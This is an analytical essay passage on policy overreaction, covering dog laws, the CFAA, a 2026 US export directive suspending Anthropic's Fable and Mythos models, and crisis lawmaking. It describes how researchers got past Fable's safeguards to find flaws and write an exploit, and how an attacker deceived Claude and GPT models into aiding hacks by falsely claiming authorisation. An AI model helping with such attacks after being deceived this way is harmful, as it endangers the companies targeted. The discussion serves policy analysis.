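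Commentators often cite the Act as a model of knee-jerk lawmaking. In *Pavlovian policy responses to media feeding frenzies?*, Lodge and Hood (2002) compared dog laws in several western European countries, and then Britain and Germany in more depth. They found that one dog bite can, in the right political conditions, leave ministers with a "forced choice". The pressure to respond may work like a reflex, but it does not determine the response. Although a crisis may temporarily clear away the usual obstacles to new policy, Lodge and Hood found at least three ways in which institutions still influenced what governments did.

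Germany also restricted particular breeds after two dogs killed a six-year-old boy in Hamburg in June 2000. Public safety there is mainly a matter for the 16 states, so they wrote separate rules with different lists. The federal parliament tried to stop the breeding of dangerous dogs nationwide by using its power over animal welfare. In 2004 the Constitutional Court struck this measure down because its real aim was public safety, which the animal welfare power did not cover, but the court let a federal import ban stand.

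### Dog bites since 1991

The BVA (2023), which represents British vets, cites a review that found no significant reduction in dog bites five years after the Act. Hospital admissions for bites in England have risen steadily since then. An expert in Countryfile's *Two years on* puts the increase at more than 50% between 1990 and 2018.

Total bites are a poor test of section 1, though. If the banned types caused 2% of bites, removing every one of those dogs would cut the total by 2% at most, and a small rise in dog ownership would hide the gain. James McNally, a witness before a committee of the UK Parliament, said that bites and deaths from the banned types had gone down while attacks overall had gone up. Deaths had been steady at about three a year, he thought, but there had been ten in the latest year. The ban may therefore have achieved its narrow purpose while people bought other powerful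 dogs. Better figures would help, but official statistics do not divide attacks or deaths by type of dog, according to BBC's *What is the XL bully ban and how dangerous are the dogs?*

The list in section 1 later became a tool that ministers already had. In September 2023 a man died after two dogs attacked him in Staffordshire, and the next day Prime Minister Rishi Sunak promised to ban the American XL Bully. Ministers did not need a new Act because they could add a type to the list by order. The UK government's *Government Response to Animal Sentience Committee* defends the decision by citing an unacceptable increase in attacks and the disproportionate part XL Bullies played in it.

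The Animal Sentience Committee (2025), an official advisory body, accepted that ministers were under substantial pressure but found that they lacked adequate data. The environment department first estimated that the UK had 10,000 XL Bullies, but owners had registered more than 50,000 by the time of the decision. Police expected to spend over £25 million in one financial year on kennels and vets' bills alone. The committee also criticised the government for taking too long, which made the effects on the dogs worse. Police recorded 32,568 dog offences in 2024, 4% more than in 2023, but one year's figures are weak evidence about a ban that had only just begun.

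The UK Parliament and ministers are still adjusting the scheme. Since November 1, 2026, owners have not been allowed to leave dogs of banned types unattended with children under 12, according to Woodgreen's *Support for XL Bully owners*. A backbencher's proposal, the *Dangerous Dogs Act 1991 (Amendment) Bill* (2026), would require ministers to consult the public and publish three years of comparative data on deaths before banning another type.

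### *WarGames* and computer crime

The film *WarGames* opened on June 3, 1983. Its teenage hero dials into his school's computer to change grades, then stumbles into a military computer and almost starts a nuclear war. President Reagan saw the film, and on June 8 he described the plot to a room of cabinet members and congressmen and asked whether it could really happen, as MEL Magazine recounts from Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory*. A week later the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff told him that it could, according to The Parallax's *Where did the CFAA come from, and where is it going?* A congressional hearing on computer security that year began with a clip from the film.

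Congress had computer crime bills before it years before *WarGames* came out, which suggests that the film played a smaller role than some accounts give it. Now I Know's *How Matthew Broderick Helped Shape American Computer Law* presents the film as the basis on which Congress acted. But Senator Abraham Ribicoff had introduced a computer crime bill in 1977, and the House Committee on the Judiciary's *Federal Computer Systems Protection Act* (1984) records a hearing on another, held on September 23, 1982, more than eight months before the film's release.

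The FBI also caught real intruders in the summer of 1983. The 414s, a group of young hackers from Milwaukee, had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. BRG's *Nervous System* gives them much of the credit for the federal law. The film and the arrests came so close together that nobody can now separate their effects.

House hearings on computer crime began that September. Kalat writes in *Nervous System* that Congress agreed that computer crime was a serious and growing threat but disagreed about what it was. None of the six bills that followed passed, but Congress worked their ideas into the Comprehensive Crime Control Act of 1984.

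The computer crimes in the 1984 Act were narrow. They covered national security secrets, the records of banks and credit agencies, and computers that the federal government used. A boy who changed his grades on a school computer would have committed none of them. The film probably helped a pending proposal pass, but it had little visible influence on what the law prohibited.

### The dispute over authorization

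The drafters borrowed from trespass law, which punishes people for entering a place without permission. The 1984 Act also covered people who had permission to use a computer but used it for a purpose outside that permission. In September 1986 a Senate committee reported on a revised bill, the U.S. Senate's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986* (1986), and Congress passed it that autumn. The new law replaced the words about purpose with "exceeds authorized access", which it defined as using permitted access to get or alter information that one is not entitled to get or alter, but it did not define "authorization".

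A fence or a locked door usually shows where permission to enter land ends, but the limit on using a computer might be a password, a rule in the staff handbook, or a website's terms of service that hardly anyone reads. This uncertainty mattered little while the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act protected only a few kinds of computer. But Congress kept widening the law, notably in 1996, until it covered practically every computer on the internet.

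Prosecutors then used the statute on conduct that its drafters had never considered. In 2006 a 13-year-old girl in Missouri died by suicide after receiving cruel messages on MySpace, a social network, from the account of a fictitious boy. A neighbour, Lori Drew, had helped to create the account. Missouri officials found no state law that covered her conduct. Federal prosecutors in Los Angeles, where MySpace kept its servers, charged Drew with computer crime for breaking the site's terms of service. A jury convicted her of misdemeanours, but in 2009 the judge overturned the verdict because, under the prosecutors' theory, almost anyone who ignored a website's terms could be a criminal.

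Appeal courts disagreed for years about when an employee with a valid password broke the law. Some held that using the password for a forbidden purpose was enough, while others held that the employee broke the law only by entering a part of the system that was off limits.

The Supreme Court chose the narrower reading of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* on June 3, 2021. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a number plate in a police database that he was allowed to use only for work. The Court held, by six votes to three, that he had not exceeded his authorized access. The test was whether the "gates" to the information were up or down for him, whatever his motive. The majority warned that under the government's reading, an employee who sent a personal email from a work computer might be a criminal. The Court did not decide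 whether a written policy can close a gate or only a technical barrier can.

Van Buren was an insider, while the film's hacker was an outsider with no permission, so the film can't be blamed for the most disputed phrase in the statute. Congress had good reason to cover insiders, since specialists in the 1980s thought dishonest employees were a greater risk than hackers. But trespass was a poor model for someone who was allowed into a system and then misused what was in it.

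### Export controls on a model behind a server

The concept of an export, like that of trespass, comes from the physical world. In June 2026 the Commerce Department had to apply it to people typing questions into a model that never leaves its servers.

The Commerce Department had few alternatives. The voluntary framework for testing models did not yet exist. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* observes that, without broader AI safety rules, the department may have had nothing to use except private, one-off directives. The Harvard Law Review essay considers the emergency economic powers behind US sanctions, which already restrict some cloud services for Russia. But Congress has exempted "informational materials" from those powers, and the Treasury, which administers sanctions, has no direct equivalent of the letter Commerce sent. Export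 law was probably the fastest tool available, though it wasn't an obvious fit.

Commerce's power to send such letters covers sales that might help a buyer develop weapons of mass destruction. The tool's features make sense for these sales, which involve an identifiable item and a suspect foreign buyer whom publicity might alert. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, argues that such rules suit separate transfers from one party to another, whereas anyone can use a hosted model at any time.

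In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes three things that Commerce might have been controlling.

| Object of control | Fit with export law | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Closest, because the weights are the technology itself | Ordinary users unaffected; foreign employees with access to the weights would need a licence |
| Dangerous answers | Arguable, if an answer is information necessary to develop or use a controlled item | Depends on how well the developer's filters work |
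| Any use of the running model | Weakest, because export law has not traditionally covered foreign use of online software | All foreign users lose access |

Lutnick's letter fell in the last row. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) lists three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which Commerce's export bureau did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. The opinions were still on the bureau's website in June. In January the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring such use under export law, which suggests that its members thought Commerce lacked the power to regulate it. The vote doesn't prove that Commerce lacked it, because legislatures sometimes spell out powers that an agency already has.

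The tool got a model offline after hours of phone calls had failed. It also gave Commerce leverage in the negotiations that followed.

It was much less suited to the flaw that Amazon had reported. A way past Fable's safeguards works for anyone who knows it, whatever their nationality. As written, the order allowed an American criminal to use Fable but shut out a security team in an allied country. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, it could have complied fully and still left the flaw open to every American.

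The letter also set no standard for repairs. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) reports that Lutnick cited "appropriate safeguards" when he eased the controls on June 26. But his second letter changed who could use Mythos 5 without changing how the model behaved. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) thinks a narrow bypass might call only for a patch and monitoring. Officials could ask Anthropic for both, but the letter did not require them.

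Several side effects came from the tool's original purpose. Because the order covered Anthropic's foreign staff, it risked shutting out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Rozenshtein sees this danger in any control of this kind. Legion LegalTech, the American company that sued, has employees in Canada. According to CEPA, the shutdown hurt cyber defenders and angered Europeans. Secrecy, which makes sense against a smuggler, left other developers unable to find out what standard they had to meet.

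Export law also did not settle whether officials should restrict a model because it has a dangerous ability or only because it adds to what adversaries can already do, a question Hoefer considers decisive. Anthropic relied on the second test, arguing that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities. The first test is easier to apply because officials don't need to know what every rival model can do, so Hoefer expects agencies to drift towards it. It is also more cautious, because nobody can take back an ability once it has spread. But almost every frontier model has some ability that an official could call sensitive.

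Export law allowed a better-fitting control. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could identify the technical features that worried it, then publish a temporary control-list entry that applied to every developer.

In November 2026 Commerce showed what it could do with more time, though this rule concerned chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to data centres abroad that will provide significant computing power to companies from China and certain other countries. The control applies to shipped hardware, so it avoids the question of whether remote use is itself an export. The rule is public and has a numerical threshold. It took effect at once, but anyone can comment on it for 60 days.

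The same rule formally removed the control-list category for AI model weights (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). An official who wanted to take a model offline within a day would probably have to send another private letter.

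## How to tell overreaction from a justified response

A badly fitting measure is not always an overreaction. If the danger is great and nothing better is available, officials may be right to use a clumsy tool. On Maor's definition, the question is whether a policy's benefits offset its social costs. A simple way to check this beforehand is to say that a measure is worth taking when

p × H × s > C

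Here *p* is the probability of the harm if nobody acts, *H* is the size of the harm, *s* is the share of the expected harm that the measure prevents, and *C* is the cost of the measure, including any new dangers it creates.

Public alarm mostly raises people's estimates of *p* and *H*. They give much less attention to the share of harm a measure would prevent, although a measure against a terrible danger is worthless if the people who pose the danger can easily get what they need elsewhere. Passing the test isn't enough to justify a measure, because a shorter or narrower one might prevent nearly as much harm with far less burden.

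### A suspension with invented numbers

Suppose someone reports a way past the safeguards of a popular AI model, and officials are considering a 14-day suspension. They estimate a 20% chance that the bypass is serious; otherwise it is trivial. If it is serious, there is a 10% chance that criminals will use it during those two weeks for an attack that does $5 billion of damage. A suspension would prevent half of the expected damage, since some attackers have other tools. It would cost users, defenders and the developer $2 million a day, or $28 million in all.

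The overall probability of an attack is 20% of 10%, or 2%. Multiplying by $5 billion and then by one half gives an expected benefit of $50 million, so the suspension passes the test by $22 million.

But engineers may be able to find out within two days whether the bypass is serious. If officials leave the model running until then, they lose two days of protection but will probably avoid an unnecessary suspension. If the danger is the same every day, a 12-day suspension of a model with a serious bypass prevents about $214 million of expected damage and costs $24 million. There is a one-in-five chance that the suspension will be needed, so waiting for the test results is worth $38 million on average. Officials could instead suspend the model during the two days of testing and continue only if the bypass proves serious, which is worth $41 million on average.

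Small changes in the assumptions can alter the ranking. Switching a product off may do one-off damage, such as broken software and lost trust, even if it soon returns. Harm done while the model is available may also be irreversible. Intruders who break into a network on the first day may still be there after the model goes offline, which weakens the case for waiting.

| Course of action | Net benefit, original assumptions | With a one-off cost of $5 million per suspension | If waiting two days makes half the preventable damage unavoidable |
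|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend for 14 days at once | $22 million | $17 million | $22 million |
| Test for two days, then suspend if serious | $38 million | $37 million | $20 million |
| Suspend during the test, continue if serious | $41 million | $36 million | $41 million |

The full suspension without a review is never the best choice here, although it passes the basic test in every column.

Now suppose rival models can do almost everything the bypass allows, so that the suspension prevents only 5% of the damage. Even if officials knew the bypass was serious, they would be spending $28 million to prevent $25 million of expected damage.

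Measures can be irreversible too. A developer can restore a suspended model in a day, but nobody can easily reopen a dismantled reactor.

### Judging the decision and judging the outcome

In the example, there would be no attack 98 times out of 100 even if officials did nothing. A fortnight without an attack is therefore very weak evidence about whether they were right to suspend the model. The same applies when a government does nothing and no attack follows.

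Judging a decision fairly means considering what officials knew at the time and what they could have found out before they had to act. An official who skips a two-hour check is responsible for not knowing its result. Outcomes are more useful across many cases than in a single one. If ten alarming reports in a row turn out to be trivial, officials should lower their estimate of how likely the eleventh is to be serious.

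### Reactors and roads

Researchers have measured the costs of a few famous reactions. In each case much of the harm came from whatever people used instead.

After the accident at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, Germany shut down more than half of its nuclear capacity within a few years. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, used hourly power plant data and a machine-learning model to estimate how the electricity system would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost output. They estimated the social cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from the higher risk of death from air pollution. emLab's *Out of phase*, a summary from UC Santa Barbara, adds that the effects persisted through 2019, even after allowing for faster investment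 in renewables.

These figures are lower than some that still circulate. In the working paper of the same title, Jarvis and colleagues (2019) estimated about $12 billion a year. The figure of 1,100 extra deaths a year in the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year* comes from that version.

Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the phase-out worthwhile. The test gives a rough estimate of how much. Suppose a major accident would cost €500 billion. To justify a cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, the closures would have to reduce the yearly chance of such an accident by 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points. This would mean that the closed reactors, if kept running, would cause such an accident about once every 60 to 170 years.

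The main doubt is about the comparison with a hypothetical Germany that kept its reactors. As *Nuclear phase-out* notes, research on the German case has relied primarily on simulation. A 2002 law had already scheduled the end of German nuclear power, and the government did not extend the reactors' lives until 2010. Some of the cost may therefore come from a phase-out that Germany would have returned to even without Fukushima.

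Japan also shut down its reactors after the accident and replaced them with more expensive fossil fuels. In *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (2021), Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi compared regions with different electricity prices. They found that people who faced higher prices used less electricity, and that more people died in very cold weather as a result. In a 2019 draft, they estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths in 21 large cities from 2011 to 2014, and concluded that the shutdown had killed more people than the accident.

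That comparison doesn't settle whether the shutdown was an overreaction. Closing reactors could only reduce the chance of another accident, and that chance was hard to estimate just after a plant had failed in a way its operators had not prepared for. The effect of prices is also hard to isolate in a country that was recovering from an earthquake and running campaigns to save power.

The third case concerns private choices rather than a policy. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, though driving was more dangerous. In *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (2006), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer found that fatal crashes in each of the 12 months after the attacks exceeded the average for the same month in earlier years. He estimated that about 1,500 people died on the road because they avoided flying. *Perception of Risk and Terrorism-Related Behavior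 Change* cites a higher estimate of 2,170.

But crash records don't show why a driver was on the road. Some people may have driven to avoid the new airport queues, and stress may have made others drive badly. The total also depends on which earlier years serve as the baseline. *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks* questions whether it is a mistake to fear a sudden mass killing more than the same number of deaths spread over years. It compares how each affects a population's size over time. But even if that fear is reasonable, it does not make a long car journey safer than a flight.

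### How big a jump Mythos was

For the June directive, *H* depends partly on how much better Anthropic's new models were at hacking than anything before them. In May 2026 many specialists thought the alarm had gone too far. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that the security industry was reacting in a more measured way than governments. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that outside tests suggested OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was just as good at finding bugs and writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw).

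The most thorough public review, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), came out on June 11, the day before the directive. It combined about 15 hacking benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can exploit flaws, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval of three to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval of one to five). The intervals overlap, but Mythos Preview had a clear lead on newer and harder tests.

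Epoch AI also explains why other testers had seen little difference. Some had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Others had used tests on which both models scored near the maximum. The sceptics' remaining argument is that GPT-5.5 had come out without causing a catastrophe, but a few weeks without one could be luck and is weak evidence that the risk is low.

Evidence of a jump in the ability to find flaws is weaker. At 21 notable organisations, the number of newly recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in usage credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch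 AI thinks the model's practical advantage in this work is that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at identifying which flaws matter.

Mythos was the first model to finish a simulated attack set by the UK's AI Security Institute, which also tested individual skills. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks. No model could do any of these tasks before April 2025. Mythos failed to complete a second simulated attack, which involved industrial equipment, though Epoch AI reports that a later version did so in three of ten attempts. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended company.

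So the advance was real, at least in turning known flaws into working attacks. Epoch AI expects that if such abilities became widely available, organisations would have to patch their software much faster to avoid a big rise in successful attacks. The government had good reason to worry about malicious users getting access to a Mythos-class model.

### Was the June directive proportionate?

The directive covered two products with very different risks. Both had the same hacking capabilities, but Mythos 5 had few users, and Fable 5 had extra safeguards meant to keep the public from using those capabilities. For Fable, the relevant danger is therefore the additional harm that the reported bypass made possible, which could be much smaller than the harm the underlying model could do.

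By Anthropic's account, Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. All eight models it tried produced the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much weaker model. If this is right, the bypass gave an attacker almost nothing that other models didn't already offer, so suspending Fable did almost nothing to prevent an attack.

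Anthropic ran these tests itself and wanted its product back, so it had a motive to find the bypass harmless. But the results are easy to check, because most of the models were public. Anthropic published them more than two weeks after the directive, so officials can't be blamed for not having them on June 12. But Anthropic said that evening that GPT-5.5 had the same level of ability. Officials could have checked this by trying Amazon's examples on GPT-5.5, which should have taken hours, or a few days at most.

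Real attackers had alternatives too. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a young man in Addis Ababa who hacked at least 14 companies using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both well behind the frontier by June. He told the models that he had permission to test the companies' security. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Uren thinks the man could by then have automated his attacks just as well with a free model on his own computer, and concludes that keeping dangerous models from criminals is "an unwinnable battle".

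That conclusion goes too far for the most advanced attacks. Uren accepts that open-weight models were still worse at finding and exploiting flaws, and Epoch AI's figures suggest that Mythos had a lead of several months. A control that preserves such a lead while defenders patch their systems might be very useful. But it would have to restrict the abilities that only Mythos had, and Amazon's bypass did not unlock those, judging by the public evidence.

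The cost is hard to measure. Anthropic described Fable as deployed to "hundreds of millions of people", though not all of them will have used it in its first three days. Users still had the company's older models, so they lost only the difference between those and Fable. Suppose that difference was worth five cents a day to each of 200 million people. Over 18 days, the loss comes to $180 million. If the danger was again a $5 billion attack and the directive prevented half of the expected damage, it was worthwhile only if the chance of an attack was above 7.2%. If it prevented 5%, the chance had to be above 72%.

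That sum leaves out other possible harms. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, feared that the order would persuade many Chinese-born researchers to leave American laboratories and make investors see these companies as riskier, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. Such doubts among investors could hurt Anthropic, which had just filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. It is not yet known how many researchers left, if any.

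Defenders lost Mythos 5 for about two weeks. The June 26 exemption restored it only to organisations on a government list, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Partners that still had Mythos Preview, which the directive did not name, probably lost little, since Epoch AI judged Mythos 5 only modestly better.

Some people blamed Anthropic for the government's alarm. The security researcher Peter Girnus, whom Kahn quotes, wrote that a company that keeps comparing its product to a weapon should expect a government to believe it eventually. Anthropic's warnings were evidence that officials had to take seriously, but they concerned what the model could do without safeguards. They gave officials more reason to worry about a working bypass, without showing that this particular bypass worked well enough to matter.

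Several facts would have made the directive reasonable. The bypass might have let ordinary users write exploits that no rival model could write. Officials might have had intelligence that a foreign service was already using Fable or about to obtain Mythos 5. Or they might have known of a weakness in a government system that the model could exploit and that engineers needed two weeks to repair. In the last case, a suspension could easily pass the test, because the harm would be large and the suspension would have a clear end.

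Some of this may be true, but the government has not published the risk assessment that Kessler cited in July, and nobody has publicly identified the organisation that reportedly gained access to Mythos. If a hostile government did have access, the case for restricting Mythos 5 is much stronger than the case for restricting Fable.

On the public evidence, a pause of a day or two while officials tested the bypass was defensible. Amazon was a credible source, the underlying model was dangerous, and officials had little time. Keeping Fable offline for 18 days looks like an overreaction, because a quick comparison with GPT-5.5 would have greatly reduced the estimated danger. We can't judge the response to Mythos 5 until we see the evidence about who had access to it.

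### Whether the government underreacted before April

The same test applies to doing too little. Preparation usually costs less than an emergency measure, so a government can justify it at a much lower probability of harm. Suppose each year brings a one-in-three chance that a new model will cause a confused response that wastes $100 million, and that good preparation would halve the waste. Preparation is then worthwhile if it costs less than about $17 million a year, even without counting any attacks it might prevent.

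Officials had reason to think the chance was high. In *5 Takes on Mythos*, foxphilip notes that the *International AI Safety Report* treated AI hacking as largely hypothetical in 2025 but described real incidents in its 2026 edition. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that by February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute had cut its estimate of the doubling time for AI hacking abilities from eight months to 4.7.

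In the government's defence, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded even the faster estimate. If Mythos was seven months ahead of the trend, a government that trusted the trend would have expected a model like it in about November 2026. It would be unfair to blame officials for not having finished a test for such a model by April.

The June executive order gave officials only 60 days to build a benchmark and a procedure for developers, and they met the deadline. Had they started in February, when the British institute published its estimate, they could have been nearly finished when Mythos appeared. By June 12 they would have had an agreed way to examine Amazon's report and someone responsible for doing it. In Maor's terms, the delay was an underreaction to a risk the administration had already acknowledged, and it made the June overreaction more likely.

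## The case for making law after an incident

Legislatures seldom prepare for incidents, though preparation usually takes few resources. John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, offers a reason in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012). He thinks the people a rule would burden nearly always defeat the people it would protect, except just after a disaster. If he is right, a legislature that follows advice to wait until tempers cool will probably never pass the rule.

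### Why a crisis may be the only chance

Coffee's argument is about finance and draws on the theory of the economist Mancur Olson. A bank that stands to lose a billion dollars from a new rule will spend heavily to stop it. Millions of investors and depositors would each gain a little from the rule, so hardly any of them will read the bill. Olson called such scattered people a "latent group". After a crash they are angry enough for a politician or campaigner to organise them, but the anger passes and the banks regain their advantage.

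Rules against systemic risk, the danger that one firm's failure will bring down others, have especially few defenders. Even the unions and pension funds that normally speak for investors may side with the banks, because stricter rules can reduce lending and jobs.

Coffee calls the resulting pattern the "Regulatory Sine Curve". A strict law passes, regulators implement it half-heartedly and enforce it weakly, and legislators later cut it back. *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (Coffee, 2018) traces this decline in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main US response to the 2008 financial crisis. Citigroup lost $27.7 billion in the crisis but still paid 124 people bonuses of more than $3 million each. Section 956 of the Act therefore required regulators to discourage bonuses that reward reckless risks. They proposed rules in 2011 and circulated new ones in 2016, but adopted neither.

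Dodd-Frank also put banks with more than $50 billion in assets under closer supervision. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion. Coffee objected that Countrywide, the largest subprime mortgage lender before the crash, had been between the two thresholds. Five years later Silicon Valley Bank, which was also in that range, collapsed after a two-day run. In its own review, the Federal Reserve partly blamed the looser rules, but also found that supervisors had noticed weaknesses at the bank and failed to make it fix them quickly.

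Coffee accepts that rushed laws can go too far, and thinks the $50 billion threshold was probably too low. But he expects lobbyists to attack the excesses anyway, so he sees a greater danger in a legislature doing too little while it can. The European Union, a partial exception, acted more slowly after 2008 but had not retreated from its reforms by 2018, perhaps because no single party can take control of it in one election.

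Frontier AI fits Olson's theory fairly well, since a few rich companies would bear most of the cost of regulation and the benefits would be spread over everyone else.

### Romano's reply

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, sees the same pattern but draws the opposite lesson. In *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*, she argues that legislators in a crisis cannot yet know what caused it. They act anyway because voters and the press punish inaction, and they adopt whatever proposals are already available, as Kingdon described.

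The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed accounting scandals at several large companies, required auditors to check companies' internal controls. Congress had copied this requirement from a 1991 law on banks, and according to Romano nobody examined whether it suited public companies of every size. It proved very expensive for small companies, and Congress took eight years to exempt the smallest ones.

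Delegating the details to experts doesn't necessarily help. Dodd-Frank required agencies to write 400 rules and conduct 87 studies, and within a year they had missed 104 rulemaking deadlines. Romano suspects that legislators delegate so much because they can take the credit if a policy works and blame the agency if it fails.

Romano (2024) later found that financial crises are associated with new legislation, and that laws passed after crises differ significantly from other financial laws in their regulatory impact. This supports Romano's description of the pattern, but a law that leads to more regulation is not necessarily worse.

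Romano's own evidence also shows that rules made in calm periods can be bad. Central bankers and bank regulators negotiated Basel II, an international agreement on bank capital, between 1998 and 2004, with expertise, time and little press attention. Yet the agreement treated mortgages and government bonds as especially safe, which encouraged banks worldwide to hold the same assets, and Romano thinks this helped make the 2008 crisis global. Romano's explanation is that markets change too fast for anyone to regulate them with confidence. If so, regulators lack knowledge at all times, and waiting for a calm period will only partly solve the problem. Basel II also counts against the suggestion in Gresham College's lecture *Bubbles, Manias and Market Failures* (2019) that the most effective financial rules were developed in normal times.

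The two scholars also disagree about where the cycle leads. Romano argues that statutes pile up and regulation becomes too heavy over the long run, while Coffee argues that it ends up too light. *Dampening Financial Regulatory Cycles* (McDonnell, 2013) compares both views with US history and finds that governments make mistakes in both phases. They deregulate during booms, when debt is growing dangerously, and tighten the rules after a crash, when the economy needs credit. McDonnell still considers the average level of regulation over time about right, and much of the system that produced it dates from the years after the crash of 1929. Without the laws passed after crises, that average would have been much lower.

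### Sunset clauses and compulsory review

Romano does not expect legislators to restrain themselves in a crisis, and so proposes that every crisis law expire after five or six years unless the legislature passes it again. By then people should know more about what caused the crisis and what the law has done. The statute would set out in advance how to judge its results. A panel of independent experts would recommend keeping, changing or repealing the law, and the legislature would vote on their recommendation even if the responsible committees ignored it. Romano and Levin, in *Sunsetting as an adaptive strategy*, add that financial firms keep innovating while the law stays the same, so even a good rule can lose its effect.

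Romano sets out and answers Coffee's two main objections to sunset clauses, which are that the industry would dominate the review because the public would have stopped paying attention, and that agencies and legislators already correct the worst provisions without a deadline. A sunset clause would also change who benefits from delay. Normally an industry has to assemble a majority to repeal a law, but under a sunset clause it only has to prevent a majority from renewing it.

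Romano replies that unions, public pension funds and plaintiffs' lawyers are well organised too, that businesses often disagree with each other, and that hearings in Congress are harder to capture than technical negotiations inside an agency. Romano also accuses Coffee of inconsistency for saying both that industry controls the agencies and that the agencies repair bad laws. This charge is weaker than it looks, because an agency under industry pressure would repair the needlessly expensive provisions and also weaken the useful ones.

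The historical evidence on sunset clauses is thin. In the late 1970s, 35 US states passed sunset laws for their administrative agencies. The reviews improved some agencies and closed some minor ones, but many states later stopped the reviews because they took so much time and money. Congress has also repeatedly renewed the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which it created with an expiry date. So a sunset clause need not lead to wholesale repeal. But an agency has staff and clients who will fight for its survival, while a safety rule that costs a rich industry money may have no such defenders.

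*Parliament, the Pandemic, and Constitutional Principle in the United Kingdom*, a study of the Coronavirus Act 2020, observes that governments sometimes offer, as concessions, sunset clauses and reviews that have no realistic prospect of changing anything.

In *Regulating in the Light*, Taub (2014) proposes a compromise called "sunlight hearings". The law would stay in force, but Congress would have to revisit it after some time. The campaigners who had pushed for the law would testify alongside the industry, so that someone present remembered its purpose. Coffee would create a permanent watchdog funded by a levy on financial firms. The watchdog's members would choose their own successors. It would comment publicly on proposed rules and might be able to delay bad ones for up to a year.

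Whether a rule should expire by default depends on who benefits if the legislature does nothing. Officials rarely hurry to give up an emergency power, so it should expire early and automatically. Measures like Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, which applied "until further notice", need an end date. A general safety duty on all developers has powerful opponents and scattered beneficiaries, so it should remain in force while a legislature reviews it. For AI, the first review should come much sooner than five years.

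### Thalidomide and the 1962 drug amendments

The history of American drug law supports Coffee's claim about timing. Reformers began trying to pass a new drug law in 1933. Congress passed one in 1938, the year after a poisonous liquid medicine killed more than 100 people, and it gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the power to demand evidence of safety before a drug went on sale.

The next major reform began with hearings on drug prices, which Senator Estes Kefauver opened in December 1959. His 1961 bill would have forced companies to license their patents to competitors after three years and to prove that new drugs worked. By the early summer of 1962, opponents in the Senate had removed much of the bill.

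The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide, a sedative, in 1957. Many women took it for morning sickness. The company withdrew it in November 1961 after doctors linked it to severe birth defects, which affected about 10,000 children worldwide. The drug never went on sale in the United States because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept rejecting the evidence of its safety as incomplete. The *Washington Post* ran Kelsey's story on its front page on July 15, 1962. The Senate passed a strengthened drug bill by 78 votes to none in August, and President Kennedy signed the final version on October 10.

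The law's main new requirement was "substantial evidence", from well-controlled studies, that a drug is effective. But thalidomide was an effective sedative that was unsafe, and the 1938 law had already allowed Kelsey to keep it off the market. The disaster gave Congress a reason to pass a requirement that Kefauver had wanted for a different purpose.

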